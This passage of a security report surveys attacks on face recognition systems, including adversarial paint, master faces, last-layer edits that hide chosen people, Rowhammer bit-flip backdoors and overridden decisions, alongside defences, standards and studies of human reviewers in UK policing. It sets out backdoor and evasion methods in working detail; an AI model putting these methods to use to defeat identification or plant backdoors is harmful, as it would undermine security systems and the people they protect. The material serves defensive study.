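| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| Average of ten extractors | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

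The photographs, as well as the paint, account for the difference between the last two columns. The researchers photographed each volunteer on a single day in good light, so a face could lose much of its score and still match. The generated pictures started from press photographs, which vary far more. Face ID would not unlock several volunteers' phones while they wore the paint, probably because its threshold is stricter. A search of a large database also needs a strict threshold, so the pattern might work better against one than the 80.2% suggests.

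In *Ghost Attack* (October 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested impersonation by placing a sheet of glass between the camera and a face, so that the camera saw the face with a faint reflection of another person's face on top. The result resembles a morph, but the faces blend in the light before it reaches the camera, and the attacker needs no access to the extractor. They report high success rates against five matchers and say that the blended faces also got past morph detectors and liveness checks.

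The evidence is weaker than this description suggests. The researchers used photographs on a laptop screen as the underlying faces instead of living people, and they set the matchers to accept 1% or 5% of strangers, far more than a border gate accepts. They expect the same results with living subjects, but a living face moves, and its brightness depends on the room light. They also did not use a camera that measures depth with projected light, which might well detect that one of the faces is a flat reflection.

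Tests of physical attacks also tend to use older models than current products do. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that existing methods concentrate on classic models. Two of these, FaceNet and ArcFace, date from 2015 and 2019. In the face paint test, the larger and newer networks resisted the attack best.

### Making the attacker use a real camera

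In an injection attack, the attacker sends a picture file straight to the software, which avoids the losses that paint, print and lighting cause. A remote service that accepts pictures from customers' own phones is more exposed to this attack than a gate with a built-in camera.

Injection detection checks where a picture came from. The camera can sign each frame with a key stored in its hardware, and the software can refuse frames without a valid signature or look for programs that imitate a camera. A signature proves only that a particular camera took the picture, so it doesn't stop someone from holding a screen in front of the lens. Liveness detection is meant to catch the screen, but it may accept a living person wearing face paint, as it did with some of the patterned faces that Le Roux and colleagues tested.

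Neither check does much to stop someone from avoiding a watchlist match, because failing one doesn't block a passer-by. An operator can only flag the person to an officer.

### Training an extractor to resist

Adversarial training adds altered photographs with correct labels to the training data, so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Its main drawback is the computing time needed to produce new attacks throughout training. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that changes features such as a face's apparent age, pose or expression and runs about 9.5 times as fast as DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this kind.

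They continued training existing extractors on a weakened version of the attack, a process designed to take a few days. Against the full attack, this training raised accuracy by up to 28.6% compared with an unprotected extractor, while other defences raised it by at most 6.0%. Against DiffPrivate, which the training had not included, the gain was up to 46.3%. These are the best results across several settings, on a test with 372 pairs of photographs.

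Training a network to resist altered faces can make it less accurate on ordinary ones, so Shapira and colleagues added a separate term for clean photographs to the training loss. They assumed that the attacker edits a digital picture, mainly to avoid recognition, so it is unknown how much the training would help against paint or a printed patch.

Cleaning the picture before recognition is less dependable. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then reconstructs it, helped against DiffPrivate but made their own attack more effective. Testing the filter against only one of these attacks would not have predicted its effect on the other. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested generated faces against hardened extractors. Most of the adversarially trained ones resisted, but not every hardened extractor did.

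### Hiding the score

An attacker can improve a pattern step by step if the system returns an exact score. Kaznacheev and colleagues built their forehead patch this way. Their software added random blobs to a blank patch, got the new scores from ArcFace, and kept the blob that lowered the score most. This took about 10,000 queries and required no knowledge of the network's weights.

Query limits slow attacks that rely on repeated queries but may not stop them. Kaznacheev and colleagues list the query limits of commercial face recognition services. Microsoft's free service allows 20 requests a minute, so 10,000 queries take a little over eight hours. At the default paid rate of ten a second, they take 17 minutes. A lock that returns only yes or no and stops accepting attempts after five failures gives the attacker almost no information.

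Hiding the score doesn't help if the attacker can develop the attack on another extractor. The forehead patch fooled FaceNet, which the attackers never queried, and the phone patterns fooled a camera that had supplied no scores. Hiding scores helps most when the attacker has to tune the attack to that one system, which is often necessary to impersonate a particular person.

### Samples that match many people

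An attacker who knows nothing about a device's owner can try a sample that matches as many people as possible. Aditi Roy, Nasir Memon and Arun Ross introduced fingerprint samples of this kind, called MasterPrints, in 2017. MasterPrints exploit the small sensors on phones, which see only part of a finger. A partial print has fewer details to tell people apart, and a phone stores several partial prints for each finger and unlocks if any of them matches. If a phone holds 30 partial prints and each has a one in 10,000 chance of falsely matching a stranger, an ordinary stranger's touch succeeds about 0.3% of the time. A MasterPrint succeeds more often because the attacker chooses it to match many prints.

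Researchers later applied the idea to faces, using software to search the output of a face generator for a "master face", a picture that matches as many people as possible in a collection of photographs. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) reports that the search takes less than a day on an ordinary computer, and recommends liveness detection as a defence. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported in 2021 that a single master face could match about 20% of the people in a collection, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000.

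Two groups disagree about how serious the threat is from master faces, which can each match many people. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggest that these faces come from crowded regions of the embedding space, where an extractor places many people close together. In simulations of someone presenting a master face to a camera, the faces generally still matched strangers, and the researchers conclude that the threat is real.

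Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, compared the master faces published by both groups with three collections of photographs, using six extractors from 2019 to 2021. At the same threshold, set to accept one stranger in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary stranger's face would match. They did no better on a collection used to create them, so the change of extractor probably explains the failure.

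These findings are compatible because master faces can work against the extractor that the attacker optimised them for, while the published ones fail against others. Terhörst and colleagues did not create new master faces for the modern extractors, so their test does not show how well an attacker with a copy of one of those networks would do. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports much better master faces than earlier work.

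Terhörst and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect master-face attacks to weaken as embeddings get longer. They calculated how many well-separated people an embedding space can hold and how many of them a single face can match. The first number grows exponentially with embedding length and the second only polynomially, so at 128 numbers or more a master face could match only a negligible share of those people. They solved the problem for lengths of 3 to 10 and extrapolated, so the exact figures for 512 numbers are unreliable. Their conclusion agrees with the simpler geometric limit on backdoors meant to match everyone.

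Both arguments depend on the extractor separating people well, but real extractors do this badly for some groups. Terhörst and colleagues note that the published master faces mostly look very old or very young. If an extractor places older women's faces close together, for example, an attacker can use one face to match many of them. Reducing differences in false match rates between groups would therefore also protect the poorly separated groups from master faces.

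#### Five tries at a lock

Suppose a lock allows five tries and each sample matches a share p of all possible owners. If the samples match independent sets of people, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^5

| Share matched by one sample (p) | Where such a share occurs | Chance with five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Master faces made for the extractor in use | 67% |
| 0.31% | Best published master face on a modern extractor | 1.5% |
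| 0.1% | Ordinary strangers, FMR of one in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.0001% | Ordinary strangers, FMR of one in a million | 0.0005% |

The 67% estimate is probably too high, because master faces tend to match the same people. Ten of the faces from 2021 together matched just over 40% of the people in the test, whereas ten independent faces that each matched 20% would have matched 89%. If each of five samples has a chance p of matching, their combined chance is p when they all match the same people and 5p when no two match the same person, so an attacker does best with samples from different crowded regions.

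A limit of five tries protects a single lock well but not a service with many accounts. An attacker who doesn't care whose account opens can make five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts without exceeding the limit. If 0.31% of attempts succeed, about 150 accounts would open. The service also has to limit the attempts from each device or network address and watch for the same face appearing under many names. A stricter threshold reduces the risk for every account.

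### Editing a finished network

An attacker can change what an extractor does without training it. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, edited the last layer of FaceNet so that it failed only for people they had chosen. The trigger is the chosen person's ordinary face. One edit makes the system fail to recognise a chosen person, and another makes it treat two chosen people as the same.

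To hide a person, the edit removes one direction from every embedding. If x is the average direction of that person's embeddings, scaled to length 1, the edited network computes

v′ = v − (v · x) x

where v is the original embedding and v · x is the part of it that points along x. This deletes what the person's pictures have in common, and the remainder varies from picture to picture, so two pictures of the same face score close to 0. Other people are nearly at right angles to x. With 512 numbers, their embeddings lose on average only 1/512 of their squared length, and their scores hardly change.

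The edit merges two people by removing the difference between their embeddings. If the embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their similarity score is 0. Removing the direction (1, −1) moves both to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the score to 1. The embeddings of each person's real pictures are scattered around these points, and the edit spreads them further apart, so the researchers also stretched the space to pull them back together.

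The tests measured how often the edited network rejected pairs of pictures of the hidden person and how often it accepted pairs showing the two merged people. Each figure is an average over 100 edits with randomly chosen people. SLLFW is a version of the LFW test in which the pairs of different people look alike and the threshold has to be stricter.

| FaceNet trained on | Test set | Hidden person rejected | Merged people accepted |
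|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 99.5% | 77.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 99.5% | 67.5% |

Accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.2 percentage points in each of these tests. The stricter threshold made the hiding edit more effective and the merging edit less effective. A border gate uses a stricter threshold than either test, so an impostor who relied on a merger might well fail there, while a person hidden from a watchlist would probably stay hidden.

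The attacker needs some photographs of the chosen people and access to the model file before a customer installs it, but doesn't need training data or access to the customer's database. Zehavi and colleagues describe an attacker who could download a public extractor, edit it and upload it again as an improved version. Developers often adjust only the last layer of a public model, so a change there would look normal. Several attackers could also edit the same file in turn. With ten people hidden in one network, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and each hidden person still went unrecognised more than 96% of the time.

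Searches for a trigger don't find these edits, because there is no added pattern. The researchers could detect them in the weights, since an ordinary last layer can produce embeddings that vary in all 512 directions and each edit removes one, which a simple calculation reveals. They then showed that replacing the missing direction with an unrelated one evades this test. A customer is better protected by getting the file directly from its original developer and comparing its hash with the published one. Comparing the network's embeddings with those of an extractor from another source might also expose an edit, but the customer would need to use pictures of the affected people.

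### A single flipped bit

An attacker can also corrupt an installed network while it is in the machine's memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and a program that reads some rows of a chip very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. This method, called Rowhammer, can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, even in memory that belongs to another program.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor with one such flip. The flip increases one weight in the network's last layer, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then computes a trigger that raises the signal passing through this weight, say from 0.1 to 10. The weight's contribution to the attacker's chosen answer grows from less than 0.1 to 15, which outweighs everything else. The trigger and the flip do almost nothing separately. In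 a test with ten possible answers, the trigger alone produced the chosen answer 14% of the time, the flip alone 10%, and the two together 99.96%.

On average, the OneFlip attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.06 percentage points. All of the networks were image classifiers with fixed categories such as animals or road signs. The trade-press article *OneFlip Attack Shows How a Single Bit Flip Can Backdoor AI*, from ID Tech Wire, extends the threat to face, fingerprint and iris recognition, but neither the article nor the research describes a test on a biometric matcher.

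OneFlip would need changes to work on a face extractor. It alters the layer that has one output for each possible answer, and developers of face extractors discard that layer after training. Enlarging a weight in the layer before it would change one number in the embedding. This might make the embeddings of people who wear the trigger resemble one another, but would not by itself make them resemble a chosen victim's.

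To use OneFlip, an attacker must also have a copy of the weights and run a program on the same physical machine as the network, and the machine's memory must be susceptible. Li and colleagues therefore judge the practical risk to be low. *ROBBIN* (2026), which studies how to adapt such attacks to particular memory chips, adds that chips differ so much that a backdoor designed for one may fail on another. The danger is greatest on shared servers, where strangers rent space on the same hardware, and least on a gate that runs only its own software.

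### Checking weights in memory

Hashing the model file when the software starts detects whether someone has swapped or edited it since the supplier approved it, but does not detect a bit that flips later in memory. The software can repeat the check, but an attacker can flip the bit between two checks. Frequent checks also take up processing time and memory capacity. An extractor with 65 million 32-bit weights occupies 260 megabytes, so at one gigabyte a second each check takes about a quarter of a second. Checking once a minute uses less than half a per cent of one processor's time, but checking before every comparison at a busy gate would cause a noticeable delay.

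Updating the network gives only partial protection. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers for five more rounds, which changed the weights. On the test with ten possible answers, the average success rate of a flip and its trigger then fell to 13%, little better than chance, but the best combination still worked 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can't see the new weights would have to find that combination by trial and error.

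Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to detect and repair flips. It is common in servers and rare in consumer devices. It may not be a lasting defense on graphics processors, where many extractors run. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first flips in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, which lowered the accuracy of some models by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that error correction stopped that attack and three similar ones, but its own method targets processors with error correction switched on.

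Checks on the weights also miss faults in the program that uses them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) degraded networks by flipping one bit in the running code. Their paper, *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, reports that the attack evaded all known defences because these monitor only the model. An operator therefore has to protect the program, the weights and the memory together.

### Changing the answer in software

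An attacker who controls the software can be accepted without a matching biometric. Ratha, Connell and Bolle's 2001 map of attack points already included a corrupted matcher and an overridden decision. A changed matcher can return a score of 0.9 for everybody, a changed threshold can let any score pass, and a changed output can turn a rejection into an acceptance. These attacks don't have a success rate as adversarial patterns do, because a change that works at all works for any face, however accurate the extractor.

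The attacks leave different evidence. If someone changes only the output, the log may show a low score, such as 0.1, next to an accepted login. Changing the score hides that contradiction, but an operator who keeps the pictures can recompute the scores on another machine. Lowering the threshold can look like routine configuration, although it can greatly increase false matches, as the tests of the police algorithm showed. Operators should therefore store the threshold in a signed file and require a second person to approve any change.

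These precautions don't help a company whose customers log in with their own phones, because the company doesn't control the phones. Suppose a banking app uses the phone's face check and then sends the bank a message that the customer has logged in. Somebody with a modified copy of the app can send the same message without any face check.

### A key that only a match can release

The bank can require proof that an attacker can't forge instead of relying on the app's report of a match. As in Windows Hello for Business, this uses a pair of keys, but here a protected chip in the phone holds the private key and the bank holds the matching public key. At each login the bank sends a new random number. The phone compares the face with the template inside its protected hardware, and the chip signs the number only if they match.

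A modified app can still report that the face matched, but it has no signature to send. Replaying an earlier signature fails because the random number is different each time. The protected hardware can also count failed attempts itself, so reinstalling the app doesn't give the attacker five more tries.

The key protects the decision only if the attacker can't reach the comparison. This was not true on the Windows computers where an administrator could replace a template. Even when the key is protected, an attacker who can alter the template, the extractor or the threshold can still change the decision.

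Releasing a key does not protect against a false match, because the chip will still sign if a master face or a patterned pair of glasses scores above the threshold. Malicious software can also wait for the real customer to log in and then have the chip sign a different request, such as a payment. A bank can reduce this risk by having the phone show the payment details on a screen that ordinary apps cannot alter and including those details in the signed message. Anyone who can enrol a new face with the customer's passcode can also get the key released, unless the chip cancels the key whenever the enrolled faces change.

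The method also doesn't work for database searches, because the person in a CCTV still holds no key and a police search returns a list of candidates instead of unlocking anything. The matching server can sign that list together with the scores, the threshold and the extractor version, so an investigator can detect later changes. But the investigator can't tell from the signature whether the server was already running an edited extractor when it produced the list.

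## What testing, standards and human review can catch

An investigator who receives a signed list of candidates still relies on someone to have tested the extractor and someone to compare the faces. Standards bodies have published methods for testing extractors, and UK police forces present comparison by eye as their main protection against false matches. Each safeguard catches only some failures, and a supplier's system could pass every published test and still contain a backdoor.

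### Accuracy tests

ISO/IEC 19795 is the international standard for measuring how often a biometric system makes mistakes. It defines error rates and explains how testers should choose people, collect samples and report results. It sets no pass mark, so a supplier who advertises a test "to ISO/IEC 19795" has not told buyers how well the product performed.

The standard includes two rules of thumb about sample size. If testers make n independent comparisons between strangers and find no false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a system with that rate would pass by luck 5% of the time. Supporting a claimed false match rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million independent comparisons with no false match. Testers who want to know an error rate to within about 30% need to observe at least 30 errors.

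Part 10 of the standard, published in 2024, explains how to measure and report differences between demographic groups but leaves buyers to decide how large a difference they will accept. Small groups and rare errors make measurement difficult. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the police algorithm at a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR for white volunteers was 0.04%. At that rate, it would take about 75,000 searches to produce 30 errors, and the laboratory ran 3,914 for all groups together.

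An accuracy test broken down by group is the best way to find a threshold that treats groups unequally, provided that testers use the same threshold as the deployed system. It won't reveal a well-made backdoor. Testers usually enrol new templates, so they also learn nothing about templates that years of automatic updates have changed.

### Liveness and injection tests

Part 3 of ISO/IEC 30107 explains how to test liveness detection. Testers present fakes to the sensor and measure the share that the system accepts as live, called the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). They also measure the share of genuine people it rejects, called the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). A buyer needs both figures, because a system that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero.

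Testers have to calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) separately for each type of fake. Suppose a liveness check accepts none of 100 printed photographs, one of 100 replayed videos and 20 of 100 silicone masks. The average is 7%, but an attacker can choose the mask and pass 20% of the time. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that pass the liveness check and also match the victim, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

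This standard has no pass mark either, so other organisations set their own. Google's rules for Android phones allow the strongest class of biometric lock to accept at most 7% of spoofing attempts, and the middle class up to 20%.

Liveness tests don't cover injection attacks, because these attacks bypass the sensor. A 2024 European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers them. It separates the route into the system, such as a program that imitates a camera, from the content the attacker sends, such as a generated video. Testers have to test the two in combination, because a system that recognises one imitation camera may accept the same video by another route.

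A good liveness result applies only to the fakes the testers tried, so a poisoned liveness check could still pass testing. A liveness check may also accept a living person whose accessories shift a template a little at each login, or a living applicant using somebody else's identity documents.

### NIST's guidelines and its taxonomy

NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines, written for US federal agencies' online services, require biometric logins to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. After five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if its liveness detection has been tested, the system must slow down further attempts or ask for another form of authentication. At that false match rate, someone who made five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts would get into about five.

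NIST limits that risk by allowing biometrics only together with a physical device that belongs to the user, so an attacker would first have to steal 10,000 phones. When people prove their identity remotely, the guidelines also require checks that the pictures come from a genuine camera.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also updated in 2025, defines terms but sets no tests or pass marks. It divides attacks on predictive models mainly into evasion (which covers adversarial examples), poisoning (which covers backdoors) and attacks on privacy. A buyer can use it as a checklist when asking suppliers which attacks they have tried on their own products. The checklist would be incomplete for a biometric system, because attacks that replace a template or override a decision mostly target ordinary software.

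The table shows which failures each safeguard could reveal.

| Safeguard | Unequal thresholds | Backdoors | Drifting templates | False enrolment | Altered decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Yes, by group and at the threshold in use | Only badly made ones | Only if testers use the live records | No | Only in the installed system |
| Liveness test | No | Rarely | Printed or replayed samples | Masks and screens | No |
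| Injection test | No | No | Injected samples | Injected pictures | No |
| Signed files and records | Only a changed setting | Only changes after signing | Unapproved updates | No | Yes, if the attacker lacks the key |
| Human review | Some false matches | Matches between unlike faces | Matches between unlike faces | Rarely a good morph | Only if somebody sees both faces |

Human review could catch some failures of every type, which may explain why organisations rely on it so heavily. Its value depends on how well reviewers compare faces and whether they examine the images at all.

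### Can people spot a false match?

The Home Office responded to the bias in the police algorithm partly by citing human checks. It said that a trained operator assesses every image a search returns, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police always look for further evidence. It argued that these checks reduce the risk that police investigate the wrong person.

Untrained people catch most false matches when the photographs are good. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 volunteers pairs of passport-style photographs that four commercial algorithms had scored. Each volunteer judged twelve pairs, nine of which showed different people. The researchers grouped these nonmatching pairs into bands by the strictest threshold each would pass, and chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band.

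The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs in the lowest band, which would pass a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000. They wrongly accepted 21% in the highest band, which would pass at one in 100,000 but not one in a million. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection "dropped by more than half", but their figures show that it fell from about 91% to 79%, while the share of errors that people missed more than doubled.

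They warn that strict settings therefore have an unintended drawback. The drawback is real but doesn't outweigh the benefit. The next table applies the volunteers' error rates to a million comparisons between strangers. For the middle band, it uses an error rate of about 10%, as the volunteers' results imply.

| FMR at the threshold | False matches by the algorithm | Left after human review | Share left |
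|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 89 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 12 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 to 3 | 21% to 29% |

The last row is a range because the volunteers saw no stranger pairs that would pass a threshold of one in a million. The strictest threshold still leaves at least 30 times fewer errors than the loosest one. That reduction is the reason to raise the threshold, but an office that does so shouldn't expect its reviewers to keep removing nine errors in ten.

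The volunteers also missed genuine matches, recognising only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, counting "not sure" as a no. These were the lowest-scoring genuine pairs above the strictest threshold, so the volunteers would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary pairs. In the highest band, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms and up to 29% from the other two, although all four algorithms were similarly accurate. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the band, so a few unusually alike faces could explain much of the difference.

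Police reviewers have a harder task than these volunteers because CCTV stills are worse than passport photographs and a search returns a list instead of one pair. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reviews an experiment in which professional face examiners searched lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications. Before US police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, an examiner chose the ninth of 243 images on a Michigan State Police list. The same review describes a comparison of older and newer algorithms, in which the more accurate ones made the examiners' task harder because their wrong candidates looked more like the person sought.

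### What a suggestion does to the reviewer

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell their volunteers what the algorithm had decided. Real reviewers usually know, and this affects their judgement. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their minds. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

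Seeing the system's answer raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own. They switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. But a reviewer is only useful as a check on the pairs that the system gets wrong, and on those pairs the number of correct answers fell by between 31% and 45%, depending on the viewing time.

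Giving people more time to look did not clearly protect them from the system's errors, but each time condition included two errors, so the experiment could have missed a difference. Hua and colleagues also chose the system's errors from the pairs closest to its threshold, which are probably hard for people too. That choice seems fair, since algorithms and people tend to struggle with the same faces.

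The way the system presents its answer also matters. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which only 10% of the pairs showed different people. The system made no errors, but no participant reached 100% accuracy. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Those who saw a similarity score were just as accurate and did not have that bias.

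People tend to miss a larger share of impostors when impostors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched face pairs when these made up 10% of all pairs, and a quarter when they made up half. Impostors are far rarer than 10% at a border gate, so an officer who checks the gate's decisions may miss an even larger share.

Scores can mislead people too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a suspect with three candidates, all presumably innocent. When the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84, people rated the face with the highest score as most like the suspect, but they did not choose it more often. In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed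 similar crimes. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% picked that candidate, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The two tasks used faces of different races, so the experiment can't show that a criminal record is more misleading than a score. The participants were also members of the public, but Stewart and Kukucka doubt that training protects against this kind of bias. The finding is directly relevant to custody photographs, because a reviewer knows that police have arrested every person in the database.

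Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and having a second person repeat the comparison without knowing the first person's answer. The reviewer could instead record a judgement before seeing the score, then record any change afterwards. That would keep the benefit of the score that Mueller and colleagues found, and an auditor could see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing it. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding the faces of people who cannot be the suspect, such as those who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one, the police know it is an error, which they rarely discover otherwise.

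### Human review in British policing

The Home Office's claim also assumes that officers make the checks. In November 2026, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published its review of how police and the National Crime Agency search stored images. Inspectors had visited seven forces and the agency that spring. They found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a potential match through further enquiries, and made 16 recommendations, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*.

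Investigators did not always check facial recognition matches before acting on them, Biometric Update reports. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors on a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits. The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

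The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, whom it relies on as trained reviewers. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the true shares could differ. Users who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply, in which case the survey understates the problem.

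Audits should reveal how often reviewers make mistakes, but only 12 of 43 police forces could show that they had done the required audits. Forces must examine 1% of their search records. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none.

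The police did not dispute the findings. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, said work on the recommendations was already under way and investigators must make further checks before acting on a match. The Home Office had said in December 2025 that police had reissued their guidance and were confident their established practices protected the public from the bias. The inspectors visited several months later, so reissuing the guidance evidently hadn't been enough.

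Human review can fail to catch a false match. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. According to Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing*, he spent ten hours in a cell, and when he asked his interviewers whether the suspect looked like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged that the arrest might have resulted from bias in the facial recognition technology. It denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves before arresting him, which would mean that their review missed the error.

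Inspectors also found that police could still search custody photographs they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them exposed to false matches. Merseyside Police had about 300,000 photographs overdue for deletion and held back from using facial recognition partly for that reason, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

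The data protection regulator has found similar weaknesses. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the regulator audited the Metropolitan Police and made 18 recommendations on searches of stored images and 11 on live cameras. All three urgent recommendations concerned stored images. The regulator still rated overall assurance as "reasonable" for both uses.

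### The EU's legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. They must also state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article sets no error rates and leaves that detail to technical standards.

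The duty covers fewer biometric systems than its wording suggests. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as live cameras and searches of stored CCTV images, as well as systems that recognise emotions or sort people by sensitive characteristics. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be. A phone lock, a company login or a gate that compares a traveller with their passport is therefore not on the list, although most of the attacks on templates and enrolment target such systems.

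These obligations were due to apply from August 2026. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* reports that a provisional deal in May moved the date, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 15 now applies to biometric systems from 2 December 2027. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were late. They fixed the new date in law, so unfinished standards alone will not delay it again.

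Systems in use before that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a supplier could sell an extractor in November 2027 without having to show any protection against poisoning. Systems for public authorities must comply even if their design doesn't change, by a deadline that the original Act set at August 2030.

No test can rule out a backdoor, so a regulator enforcing Article 15 will probably have to ask for records of where the data and models came from and evidence that the provider tried known attacks, instead of a certificate that the model has no backdoor.

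Under Article 14 of the Act, nobody may act on a remote identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border work. If two reviewers each miss 21% of hard false matches, both will probably miss more than the figure of about 4% expected from independent errors, because people tend to be fooled by the same faces. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer hardly counts as separate.

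### The UK's plan

The AI Act does not bind British police. On 4 November 2026 the government set out a plan in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. It intends to pass legislation giving police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations when they use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The measures would go into the Police Reform Bill.

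Biometric Update reports that the new body could pause deployments and that police would have to provide independent test evidence that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the police have to test. The replacement algorithm from Idemia treated every group alike at some thresholds but not at others. If the evidence covered only the algorithm, a force could pass the test and then choose a looser threshold, much as chief constables did in November 2024. A rule could prevent this by tying approval to a particular threshold and database size and requiring new evidence for any change.

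William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan for facial recognition oversight but said it lacked detail. In Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*, he asks who will judge whether a technology is effective and acceptable, which safeguards will be in the law and which only in a code of practice, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He wants answers before the bill reaches Parliament.
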